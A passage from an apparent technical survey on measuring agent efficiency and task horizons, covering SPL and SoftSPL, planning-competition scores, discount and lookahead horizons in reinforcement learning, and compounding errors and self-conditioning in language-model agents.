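where M is an upper bound on the expected distance to the goal from any state, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. Xu and colleagues' algorithm matches this bound for large K, apart from logarithmic factors. It draws several guesses about the transition probabilities from what it has seen so far and plans with the most favourable guess for each action, which encourages it to try actions it knows little about.

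Dividing the bound by K shows that, in the worst case, the average gap per run shrinks no faster than 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many runs. Some of the gap in early runs therefore comes from having to learn an unfamiliar environment.

### Success weighted by path length

A single score for success and efficiency can avoid infinite values by turning the ratio upside down. The fraction d/T is 1 for the shortest possible run, falls towards 0 as the run gets longer, and is exactly 0 if the agent never arrives. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended an average of this kind as the main measure for robots that navigate. It is the success weighted by path length (SPL) that Liu and colleagues used for robots searching homes. In terms of d and L, it is

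SPL = (1/N) · Σ xᵢ · dᵢ / max(Lᵢ, dᵢ),

where N is the number of runs and xᵢ is 1 if run i succeeds and 0 if it fails. For robots, both lengths are in metres. The maximum in the denominator caps each run's score at 1. Giving every failed run a zero slightly underestimates a slow agent, since a censored run might have succeeded later. On the grid with B = 20, such a run could have earned up to 8/21, or about 0.38.

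The direct agent's SPL is 0.6 · 1 = 0.6, and the wandering agent's is 1 · 8/16 = 0.5. The direct agent scores higher even though it fails in 40% of its runs and the wandering agent never fails. In SPL, doubling the length of every path lowers the score as much as failing half the runs. A warehouse with fast, cheap robots and staff to rescue the stuck ones might accept that trade-off, but someone who needs medicine delivered would not. Reporting the success rate and the average efficiency of successful runs separately lets readers choose their own weights.

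Anderson and colleagues also require the agent to signal that it has finished, so a robot fails if it passes the goal without noticing. They expected an SPL of 0.5 to be good in complex, unfamiliar environments. Two years later, *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (Datta, Maksymets and colleagues, 2020) cited agents that reached 99.6% of their targets by nearly the shortest path when they had perfect information about their own position.

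*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan et al., 2020) describes several faults in SPL. A robot that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the permitted radius scores zero, the same as one that never moves. Nearly identical runs can score close to 1 or exactly 0, depending on whether the robot happens to stop just inside or just outside the radius, so evaluators need many runs for a stable average. Scores from different sets of tasks are not comparable, because a two-metre detour reduces the score to 0.67 on a four-metre path but only to 0.95 on a forty-metre one.

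SPL does not penalise turns and pauses, because they add no distance. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that the shortest path is not always the fastest, since a robot may have to slow down for tight turns that a longer, smoother route avoids. Counting actions or seconds fixes this, but makes it harder to compare robots with different controls.

### Partial credit for near misses

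Datta and colleagues proposed SoftSPL to distinguish near misses from complete failures. It replaces the success indicator with the fraction of the original distance that the agent has covered:

SoftSPL for one run = (1 − d_end/d) · d / max(L, d),

where d_end is the distance still left when the run ends. The score is negative if the agent finishes further from the goal than it started.

In their tests, an agent with no information about its position succeeded in only 9.9% of episodes and had an SPL of 0.096, but its SoftSPL was 0.726 because it usually got most of the way to the goal and then stopped in the wrong place. An agent with perfect position information scored about 0.87 on both SPL and SoftSPL. SPL alone could not show that the first agent's problem was knowing when to stop, but SoftSPL could.

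The same leniency can reverse a ranking. When the robot's movements were noisy, a conventional system that built a map and planned a route succeeded in 70% of episodes, while Datta and colleagues' retrained agent succeeded in 6%. The conventional system's SPL was higher (0.267 against 0.047), but its SoftSPL was lower (0.301 against 0.576) because it took long routes. On the grid, an agent that always makes seven good moves and stops one cell short of the goal would have a SoftSPL of 0.875, while the wandering agent, which always reaches the goal, would have 0.5.

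SoftSPL is therefore useful for finding out why a navigation system fails, but unsuitable as a measure of completed work. It is even less suitable for tasks with dead ends. For example, an agent that deletes an essential file may end up infinitely far from the goal and score minus infinity, whatever progress it had made.

### Scores for plans

The International Planning Competition, which compares programs that find sequences of actions, uses nearly the same formula as SPL to score plans that need not be optimal. A solved task scores C*/C, where C is the cost of the lowest-cost plan the program found and C* is the cost of a reference plan, and an unsolved task scores 0 (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023 International Planning Competition*). The competition adds up the scores, while SPL averages them.

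The two scores count different things. A planning program has 30 minutes per task and is scored only on the best plan it finds, however many others it discards. An agent acting in an environment is scored on every step it takes. The wandering agent's 16 steps therefore include its mistakes, but a planner could make the same mistakes during its search and still submit an eight-step plan.

Taitler and colleagues stress that the reference plan should be independent of the competitors. Otherwise, a new planner can change the ranking of the existing ones. For example, planner A finds plans of cost 10 and 20 for two tasks, and planner B finds plans of cost 20 and 12. If the best competing plan for each task is the reference, A scores 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and B scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If a third planner then finds a plan of cost 5 for the first task, A's total drops to 1.1 and B's to 1.25, so B overtakes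 A although neither has changed its plans.

The International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema* for 2008 allowed the best competing plan as the reference plan whenever the organisers could not find an optimal one. In 2023, the organisers found optimal plans for most tasks and, for most of the rest, plans at least as good as any competitor's. They needed a competitor's plan in very few cases.

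The number of solved tasks does not measure plan quality. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning tasks, more than the 234 solved by Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition. When the task was to rearrange stacks of blocks, the model often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This always works, but if only the top block of a tall stack is out of place, it takes far more moves than necessary.

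### Which extra steps are waste

In a deterministic task, the gap can be divided exactly among the steps of a successful run. If a step takes the agent from state s to state s′, its excess is

1 + d(s′, g) − d(s, g),

which is the step itself plus any change in the remaining distance. Adding the excesses over a whole run cancels all the intermediate distances and leaves L − d. On the grid, a move towards the goal has an excess of 0, a move into the edge has an excess of 1, and a move away from the goal has an excess of 2, because the agent must also make up the lost ground. If the wandering agent never hits the edge, its 16 steps consist of 12 moves towards the goal and 4 away from it. The four wrong moves account for the whole gap of 8.

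This accounting shows where the extra steps occur but not whether the agent could have avoided them. Looking around and walking into a wall both have an excess of 1, since neither changes the distance. The difference is in what the agent learns. If d_u is the uninformed distance, the best average for an agent that does not know where the goal is, then

L − d = (d_u − d) + (L − d_u).

The first bracket is the number of extra steps caused by missing information, and only the second is avoidable. In the two-corner task, where d = 4 and d_u = 8, an agent that averages 11 steps has a gap of 7 steps, of which 3 are avoidable.

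*Information gathering* is worthwhile when it saves more steps than it takes. Suppose the goal is in the left corner with probability q ≥ ½, and asking where it is takes c steps and gives a certain answer. An agent that doesn't ask tries the left corner first and needs 4q + 12(1 − q) = 12 − 8q steps on average. An agent that asks needs 4 + c steps, so asking is better when c < 8(1 − q). If asking takes one step, the agent should ask when q is 0.5 or 0.75 but not when it is 0.95.

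*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) argues that the right amount of exploration depends on the agent's uncertainty and the costs of its actions. It found that language-model agents did not explore optimally even in simple settings, although a small model could follow the optimal policy on a synthetic problem. Its method therefore gives agents explicit probabilities to reason with.

Looking first can also shorten a run. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), five models played a grid game with actions for scanning and measuring. GPT-5 mini used these actions more than other leading models early on and finished in few steps. The models also differ in other ways, so this is only a correlation. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) compared cautious and aggressive strategies in a game of finding a coin in a set of rooms. Cautious agents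 made more calls to the game because they looked at each room, while aggressive ones had more failed attempts. Both numbers grew as the shortest path lengthened from 2 moves to 6. Which strategy is more wasteful depends on how heavily a failed attempt is counted relative to a look.

Detours are harder to judge, because a wrong turn may be obvious only afterwards. *LAMB* (2026) judges an action by the information the agent had before taking it, so exploring an unknown place is not redundant just because a more direct route existed. It does count an action as redundant if the agent keeps searching after finding the target or observes the same fact again. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, relies more on hindsight. It compares runs against known solutions and counts inspecting files outside those solutions as unnecessary exploration, which occurred in 9.6% of failed runs and 6.1%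 of successful ones. By the standard in *LAMB*, some of those inspections may have been reasonable guesses.

Repeated failures are the clearest waste of steps. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) labels a first failed attempt as exploration if it reveals something useful, such as a missing tool, and the agent adapts. It labels further attempts along the same ruled-out path as noise. *LAMB* gives the example of trying a locked door again without having found the key.

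Avoiding such repetition can save many steps. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that averaged about 22 steps per run in ALFWorld, a simulated household, compared with about 32 for an agent trained with the algorithm GiGPO. The new agent visited more distinct places but returned to fewer of them. It saved steps by avoiding repeated failures rather than first ones.

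Checking lengthens a run even if it finds nothing wrong. Suppose a form takes 13 actions to complete, a review takes one more and catches every mistake, and a mistake discovered after submission means starting again. The review saves steps on average if the chance of a mistake is above 1/13, or about 8%. If submitting the form sends a payment that nobody can recover, the review may be worthwhile even if mistakes are much rarer, but a step count does not include the lost money. SPL and similar scores penalise every check that finds nothing, so an agent trained to maximise them has an incentive to stop checking.

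Redundant steps do not reliably distinguish successful runs from failed ones. In *AgentLens*, 50.7% of successful runs contained redundant steps, compared with 47.6% of failed runs, partly because the best successful runs were longer and more thorough. Cycles were a better sign of failure, as they were 32% more common in failed runs. Each cycle used an average of 7.8 steps in failed runs and 4.6 in successful ones.

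### Required and realized length

Wang, Wen and colleagues distinguish the *required* horizon of a task from the *realized* horizon of a run. They note that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. In the notation used here, d = 20, L = 80 and the ratio L/d is 4.

Their run with the renamed chat account is a more extreme case. The agent spent 81 of its 98 actions waiting for a reply that could not come, which brought it no closer to the goal. Because the run failed, its length is not even an upper bound on d. The log twice showed evidence against the agent's belief, and checking the message's recipient once could have avoided most of the 81 turns.

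Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it affected the outcome was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Much of a failed run's length can therefore be work built on an early mistake. Adding a step near the start to check for errors may prevent dozens of steps later.

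### Fewer turns, more tokens

An agent can save steps in one unit by spending more in another. If |a_t| is the number of tokens in its output at turn t, the token horizon in *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* is

H = |a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_n|

for a run of n turns. An agent that takes 16 turns of 50 tokens each has H = 800. One that takes 8 turns of 400 tokens has H = 3,200. The second agent's inefficiency gap in turns may be zero, but it generates four times as much text.

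The token count can also fall while the number of turns stays the same. The paper's method finds strings that recur often and have a predictable continuation, such as the fixed wording of a tool call, and replaces each with a single new symbol. It leaves search queries and other specific details in full. With the model Qwen3-8B, this cut action tokens by 27.1% on a set of factual questions, 9.2% on programming tasks and 2.9% on web tasks, and scores were slightly higher than with the standard methods tested. If the method replaces too much, it can replace the search query itself, and performance collapses.

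Token counts also vary with how a task is worded. Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the meaningful names in their planning tasks with random strings, which leaves the goal distance unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro then used many more reasoning tokens, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536, and solved 231 tasks, down from 245 with the original names.

Some of this hidden text is wasted, like the extra steps in a detour. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) divided written reasoning into steps and mapped which steps depended on which. On average, 49.0% of the steps were removable or in an inefficient order, and only 6.6% were checking or exploration. The paper compared the reasoning with an approximate shortest path through the steps the model had already written, so it did not account for shorter arguments made of completely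 different steps. Tokens in general have no comparable goal distance, because the minimum number needed to solve a task depends on the model's vocabulary, and adding one symbol can change that number. Evaluators can report tokens alongside turns, but without a goal distance d they cannot calculate an inefficiency gap for tokens.

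## Effective horizon in reinforcement learning theory: discounting and lookahead

In reinforcement learning theory, "effective horizon" can mean the discount horizon, 1/(1 − γ), or the lookahead horizon, which measures how much search it takes to find the best next action.

### The discount horizon

Discounting multiplies a reward that is k steps away by γ^k. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted total is

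V = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Everything after the first term is γ times the whole series, so V = 1 + γV, which gives

V = 1/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an endless stream of equal rewards has the same total value as 100 undiscounted rewards, so the discount horizon is 100 steps. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps.

Rewards beyond the discount horizon still count, but their weight shrinks gradually with distance. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and the first 100 steps of an endless stream of equal rewards make up only 63% of the discounted total. A reward 500 steps away keeps 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its value.

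Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, calculate how many steps an agent has to consider if it can tolerate an error of ε in the total. Suppose the expected reward at each step is between 0 and R_max. The rewards after the first h steps form another geometric series that starts h steps late, so they add at most γ^h · R_max/(1 − γ). This is no more than ε if

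h ≥ (1/(1 − γ)) · ln(R_max / (ε(1 − γ))).

Kearns and Singh call the right-hand side the ε-horizon time. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, and ignoring rewards after step 461 changes it by at most 1. Reducing this error to 0.1 takes 691 steps. They use the bound to prove that an algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy in a number of actions polynomial in the discount horizon and the number of states.

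The discount horizon depends on γ and not on goal distance. On the five-by-five grid, the goal distance d is 8 whether γ is 0.5 or 0.99. An agent can also aim for a goal far beyond its discount horizon. If the only reward is at the goal, arriving sooner always gives a larger discounted reward, however small, so a planner that calculates exactly will take the shortest route.

Discounting affects which reward an agent chooses when it can have only one. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 0.01 now or a reward of 1 after 500 steps. With γ = 0.99, the distant reward is worth 0.0066 now, so the agent takes the small one. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the distant reward's present value to 0.61, and the agent chooses it instead.

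### Why a shorter planning horizon can work better

An agent can plan with a different discount factor from the one used to evaluate its policy. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) call the evaluation factor γ_eval and the planning factor γ. A smaller γ saves computation, and they found that it can also produce a better policy if the agent has estimated the transition probabilities from limited data.

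Their explanation is overfitting, in which a flexible method fits the noise in its data. With γ = 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If it knows the rewards and there are no ties, it will choose the same policy whatever its estimates of the transition probabilities. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some set of transition probabilities. With S states and A actions, the number of such policies grows from 1 to at least A^(S−2), out of A^S policies in total, unless every state offers the highest reward. With more candidate policies, errors in the model are more likely to make a poor one look best.

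Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss compared with the best policy. If the agent has seen n outcomes of each action in each state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

R_max · [1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)] + (2R_max/(1 − γ)²) · √(ln(2 · S · A · |Π_γ| / δ) / (2n)),

where |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal with planning factor γ. The first term is the cost of short-sightedness. It is proportional to the difference between the two discount horizons and disappears when γ = γ_eval. The second term is the cost of errors in the model, which rises with γ and falls as the agent collects more data.

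The bound shows why an intermediate γ can be best, but it is too loose to help choose one. With γ_eval = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the first term alone is 90 at γ = 0.9, and no policy's loss can exceed 100 anyway.

In experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and 2 actions, set γ_eval to 0.99, and estimated each model from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions. The best planning factor averaged less than 0.65, which is a discount horizon of under 3 steps in tasks with a true discount horizon of 100. It rose with the number of runs.

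These tasks suit a planner with a short horizon. Every state offers some reward, and each action can lead to five of the ten states, so the agent is never far from any state. By contrast, on the five-by-five grid with a reward only at the goal, a planner that looked one step ahead would rate all moves equally until it was next to the goal.

The same trade-off appears when the model is accurate but the agent can sample only some of the possible futures. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, which searches by sampling futures, on the RockSample benchmark, where episodes usually last hundreds of steps. They tried search depths of up to 20 steps, and an intermediate depth always scored highest. The best depth increased as they raised the number of sampled futures from 5,000 to 100,000.

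A single planning horizon may not suit every part of a task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, according to how much model error accumulates around it. Agents trained this way learned more efficiently than model-free agents and other model-based agents. When the model is accurate, the loss from shallow planning depends on the task. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss.

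### Search that ends in random play

The second "effective horizon" comes from an attempt to explain why reinforcement learning works as often as it does. Popular algorithms explore largely by trying random actions. This should fail on long tasks, because a deterministic task with A actions and runs of B steps has A^B possible action sequences, and perhaps only one of them earns a reward. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that trying sequences in random order has a 50% chance of finding the best one within B · ⌈A^B/2⌉ steps. They also prove that for every algorithm there is a task on which it can save at most one run compared with trying sequences in random order.

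Real tasks are usually easier. Laidlaw and colleagues noticed that in many of them, an agent can find the best action by asking how well it would do if it took that action and then played randomly. They built this idea into an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which has two settings, a search depth k and a number of rollouts m. A rollout is a trial run played to the end. GORP chooses the actions for a run one at a time:

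1. It lists all A^k sequences of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence, it plays m runs. Each run repeats the actions chosen so far, follows the sequence, and then takes random actions until the run ends.
3. It averages the reward that each sequence earned over its m runs.
4. It finds the sequence with the highest average and keeps only the first action of that sequence.
5. It moves on to the next action and starts again from step 1, until it has chosen all B actions.

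GORP makes B choices, tries A^k sequences for each, and plays m runs of B steps per sequence. The total is B² · A^k · m steps, which equals B² · A^(k + log_A m). The exponent defines the lookahead horizon:

H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k),

where m_k is the smallest number of rollouts with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. With four actions, for example, a depth of 2 and 64 rollouts give H = 2 + 3 = 5. Multiplying the rollouts by four costs as much as searching one step deeper, so both add 1 to H.

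GORP therefore needs B² · A^H steps. If H is much smaller than B, this is far below the worst case, which is exponential in the full length of the run. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any H up to B, there are tasks with a lookahead horizon of at most H on which every algorithm needs a number of steps proportional to A^H.

### A corridor and a combination lock

Two of their examples show that the lookahead horizon is independent of goal distance. Each task has ten steps, with one right and one wrong action at each step. The agent must take ten right actions in a row to reach the goal, and a single mistake puts the goal out of reach for the rest of the run, so d = 10 and B = 10 in both tasks. The tasks differ in when the agent receives reward: in the corridor it receives 1 for each right action until its first mistake, while in the combination lock it receives 1 only after the tenth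 right action.

In the corridor, a correct action always earns at least 1 and a wrong one earns 0. GORP can tell them apart with a depth of 1 and a single rollout, so H = 1 + log₂ 1 = 1, and this would hold even if the corridor were a thousand steps long.

The first action in the lock seems to make almost no difference under random play, which opens the lock only once in 512 attempts after a right first action and never after a wrong one. If GORP breaks ties at random, the lowest H at which it succeeds at least half the time is 6 + log₂ 7 ≈ 8.8, reached with a depth of 6 and 7 rollouts. The lock's effective horizon is therefore close to its full length of ten steps.

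| Ten-step task | Goal distance d | Lookahead horizon H | Steps GORP needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 1 | 200 |
| Combination lock | 10 | 8.8 | 44,800 |

GORP is a poor way to open the lock because it repeats its search for every action. Trying combinations in random order gives an even chance of opening it in only 5,120 steps.

The corridor stays easy even if all its rewards arrive at the end of the run. Each rollout continues to the end, so it still collects 1 for every right action before the first mistake. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with the *effective planning window*, the number of steps ahead an agent must search if it ignores all later rewards. The window is 1 in the original corridor but 10 in the version with delayed rewards.

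Misleading rewards can make a task harder than the lock. Suppose the lock also gives an immediate reward of 0.75 for a wrong first action. Even if the agent knows exactly how much reward random play would earn on average after each sequence, a nine-step search gives the right first action a value of only 0.5. The agent has to search all ten steps to find that the right action is better.

### Tasks that pay only for reaching a goal

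Many tasks give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. In these tasks, a depth of 1 is always enough, given sufficient rollouts. Random play after an action can succeed exactly when the goal can still be reached in the time left, so any action that leads to success in a rollout is a good one.

The number of rollouts depends on how often random play succeeds. Let p be its lowest probability of success after any action that leaves the goal within reach. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

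H ≤ 1 + log_A(ln(2B)/p).

On the five-by-five grid with B = 20, in the worst case the agent is still in the starting corner with eight moves left. Only 70 of the 4⁸ = 65,536 possible move sequences reach the goal, so p is about 0.0011 and H is at most 6.9. The true value may be much lower, because GORP rarely gets into such a bad position. For a small MiniGrid room, where an agent can turn left, turn right or go forward and has 100 steps, the theorem gives an upper limit of 8.52 for H. A more careful calculation by Laidlaw and colleagues shows H is less than 1.64.

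A low lookahead horizon H does not mean that an efficient policy is easy to find. If the reward is 1 for arriving within 20 steps and there is no discounting, a 16-step path earns the same reward as an 8-step one. H here measures how hard it is to find any policy that succeeds in time, so it gives no information about the inefficiency gap.

### How well lookahead predicts learning

Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic environments, to test whether the lookahead horizon predicts how real algorithms behave. It contains 67 environments based on Atari video games, 55 levels from the Procgen games and 33 MiniGrid worlds. For each environment, they used a program to list every reachable state, up to tens of millions, and the result of every action. They limited runs to between 10 and 200 steps to keep this manageable. In most of the Atari games, one step holds an action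 for 30 frames, so a 50-step run lasts about 25 seconds.

They then trained agents with two standard algorithms for up to 5 million steps. PPO gradually makes successful actions more likely, while DQN trains a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will bring. The table counts environments by whether PPO found an optimal policy and whether the action that looks best under random play is always optimal:

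| | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Best action under random play is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Best action under random play is not always optimal | 15 | 36 |

The shortcut works in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO succeeded in 77% of those and in 29% of the others. Even where the shortcut works, the right action may be only slightly better under random play, so finding it can take a huge number of rollouts. This may explain the 24 failures in the first row. The lookahead horizon accounts for the number of rollouts through m.

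Laidlaw and colleagues compared five formulas for the number of training steps. The first is the worst case. The second multiplies the numbers of states, actions and steps per run, which gives the training steps needed by a method that explores systematically. The third uses the covering length, the number of random runs it takes to try every action in every state. The last two use the planning window and the lookahead horizon. Correlation and typical error are for the environments that the algorithm solved, and accuracy is for predicting which ones it would solve.

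| Formula | Rank correlation (PPO, DQN) | Typical error factor (PPO, DQN) | Accuracy (PPO, DQN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24, 0.15 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰, 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 63%, 76% |
| States × actions × steps | 0.26, 0.31 | 20, 31 | 67%, 77% |
| Covering length | 0.35, 0.27 | 6.3 × 10⁶, 3.9 × 10⁶ | 72%, 85% |
| Planning window | 0.69, 0.58 | 1.1 × 10⁵, 8.0 × 10⁴ | 75%, 85% |
| Lookahead horizon | 0.81, 0.74 | 31, 67 | 86%, 86% |

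The lookahead horizon ranks the environments by difficulty better than the other formulas do. Its correlations are about as high as the correlation of 0.77 between PPO and DQN. It is clearly more accurate than the other formulas for PPO, but only one point more accurate for DQN. DQN solved 117 of the 155 environments, so always predicting success would be right 75% of the time.

Adding small rewards for progress, such as opening a door, to the MiniGrid worlds gave mixed results. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window's predictions correlated less well for PPO, at 0.20, but better for DQN, at 0.70.

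Computing the lookahead horizon requires a complete table of the environment, which is rarely available. It also doesn't account for generalisation, an algorithm's ability to apply what it has learned in one state to similar states. Finally, it depends on the policy used for the rollouts, so replacing the random policy with one trained on human play can change H even though the task is the same.

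### Lookahead when outcomes are random

GORP relies on getting back to the same state by repeating the same actions, which fails when outcomes are random. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, therefore define a version of the lookahead horizon that does not refer to GORP:

H̄ = min over k of [k + log_A(1/Δ_k²)].

Here the agent looks k − 1 steps beyond its next action and assumes random play after that. A depth k counts only if the action that looks best is always optimal. Δ_k is the smallest gap, over all states, between the values of the best and next-best actions, with rewards scaled so that a run earns at most 1. A smaller gap increases H̄ because the agent has to estimate values more precisely. With four actions, halving the gap adds 1 to H̄.

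The two definitions can give quite different numbers. In the ten-step corridor, each reward is worth 0.1 after scaling, so Δ₁ = 0.1 and H̄ = 1 + log₂ 100 ≈ 7.6, compared with H = 1. For the lock, H̄ is 10. The two tasks differ much more at 100 steps, where H̄ is about 14 for the corridor and 100 for the lock.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues also replaced GORP with SQIRL, an algorithm that explores randomly, as GORP does, but trains a neural network to estimate the value of actions across many states instead of averaging the results of repeated visits to one. They tested it on versions of the BRIDGE environments in which each new action has a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. In more than half of these environments, an agent could earn at least 95% of the best possible reward by always choosing the action with the highest expected reward if all later actions were random.

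PPO solved 96 of the 155 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. This supports the idea that the standard algorithms succeed on tasks that need little lookahead. But SQIRL's results benefited from a separate search in each environment for the best depth, from 1 to 5, and the best number of runs.

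### Lookahead in language models

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. Writing a solution is a deterministic task in which each action adds text and only a correct final answer is rewarded. The paper proves that in such a task it is optimal to choose the action with the highest value when all later actions are uniformly random. This agrees with the theorem for goal tasks, and that theorem also explains why the task is still difficult. Random text almost never ends in a correct answer, so p is tiny and the lookahead horizon can be very long, even though a depth of 1 is enough in principle.

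In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested lookahead in language-model agents. The agents answered questions by following links through a graph of facts that always contained a path to the answer. All the agents used the same model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, and the same link scores. One chose the link with the best immediate score, another used beam search, which keeps several promising paths at once, and a third simulated where each link would lead before choosing.

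As the number of required links grew, accuracy fell quickly for the first two agents and more slowly for the agent that looked ahead. Wrong first choices caused much of this drop. All the agents performed equally well when forced to start with a correct link, and all failed when forced to start with a tempting but wrong one.

The first agent is more short-sighted than GORP with a depth of 1, because it sees only the immediate score, whereas GORP plays every run to the end before it judges an action. The goal distance d is the number of links in the shortest path, so difficulty did grow with d in this experiment. But a longer path also gives an agent more chances to meet a misleading score, and the comparison does not separate this effect from the effect of distance itself.

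## Experiments that lengthen a task and hold the rest fixed

Longer tasks tend to be harder in other ways too. A large software project takes more steps than a small one, but it also has more files and vaguer instructions. To isolate the effect of length, researchers build tasks that differ mainly in goal distance and compare success rates across them. They need a baseline, because success should fall with length even if the steps get no harder.

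### What compounding errors predict

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the run. If mistakes are independent, the success rate on a task with goal distance d is p^d. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

d = ln s / ln p.

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this gives 69 steps. Other values show how sensitive the length is to small changes in accuracy:

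| Accuracy per step | Success drops below 80% at step | Success drops below 50% at step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 224 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 2,232 | 6,932 |

Cutting a model's error rate to a tenth lets it complete tasks about ten times as long. On a test of single questions, the same improvement, from 99% to 99.9% accuracy, looks tiny. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can make progress seem to be slowing while the length of the tasks models can complete is growing fast.

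The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that mistakes are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. On the slippery grid, it gives the correct success rate (17%) for a budget of 8 steps, which leaves no room for a failed move. It is wrong for a budget of 15 steps, which lets the agent retry failed moves and raises the success rate to 99.6%.

The formula also fails when p is an average over different kinds of task. If an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half, its average accuracy is 95%. The formula then predicts 7.7% success at 50 steps, but the true figure is just over 50%, nearly all from the tasks on which the agent never errs. A success rate that falls more slowly than p^d may therefore reflect a mixture of tasks rather than an ability to recover from errors.

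A success rate that falls faster than p^d has two possible explanations. Accuracy may get worse as the task goes on, or the agent may be allowed a fixed number of mistakes, which it is more likely to exceed on longer tasks. With p = 0.95 and one mistake allowed, success is 98% at 5 steps. Extrapolating from that figure as if errors compounded would give 91% at 20 steps, but the actual rate is 74%. To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment needs a task in which a single mistake causes failure.

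### A running sum with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues built such a task, which requires neither planning nor outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the evaluator supplies one or more words, and the model looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Each lookup and addition counts as one step. The evaluator dictates every step, so the model cannot take a shorter or longer route.

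The experiment used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, both released in 2025, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first step. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

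Models were nearly perfect at the individual operations over long runs, when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total of numbers that the prompt supplied directly. It declined most when they had to both look up each number and update the total.

The accuracy of single turns also fell as runs went on, even though Sinha and colleagues scored each update against the model's own previous total, so an early mistake did not make later additions count as wrong. To test whether the cause was the growing text or the mistakes already in it, they rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers with a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, which is an effect of length. Adding errors lowered their accuracy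 further. The much larger models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free record, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

A model becomes more likely to make a mistake when it has its own earlier mistakes in its context, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. This violates the assumption of independent errors, but it cannot explain why the strict success rate drops below the prediction. A run counts as a success only if it contains no mistakes, so until the run fails, there are none in the context. The drop must come from something else, such as the growing length of the context. Self-conditioning matters in tasks where an agent could still recover after a mistake, because it makes recovery less likely.

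Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting all but the most recent turns also helped, though this is safe only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. When told to recheck their previous total, Gemma3 models improved in the early turns but filled their context sooner. The reasoning Qwen3 models hardly improved, sometimes because they made arithmetic errors during the check.

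Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that failures resembling it make up 48% of all failures in the household simulator ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. These figures are rough because they come from reading the annotations, and an agent that repeats a useless action may not have found a better one.

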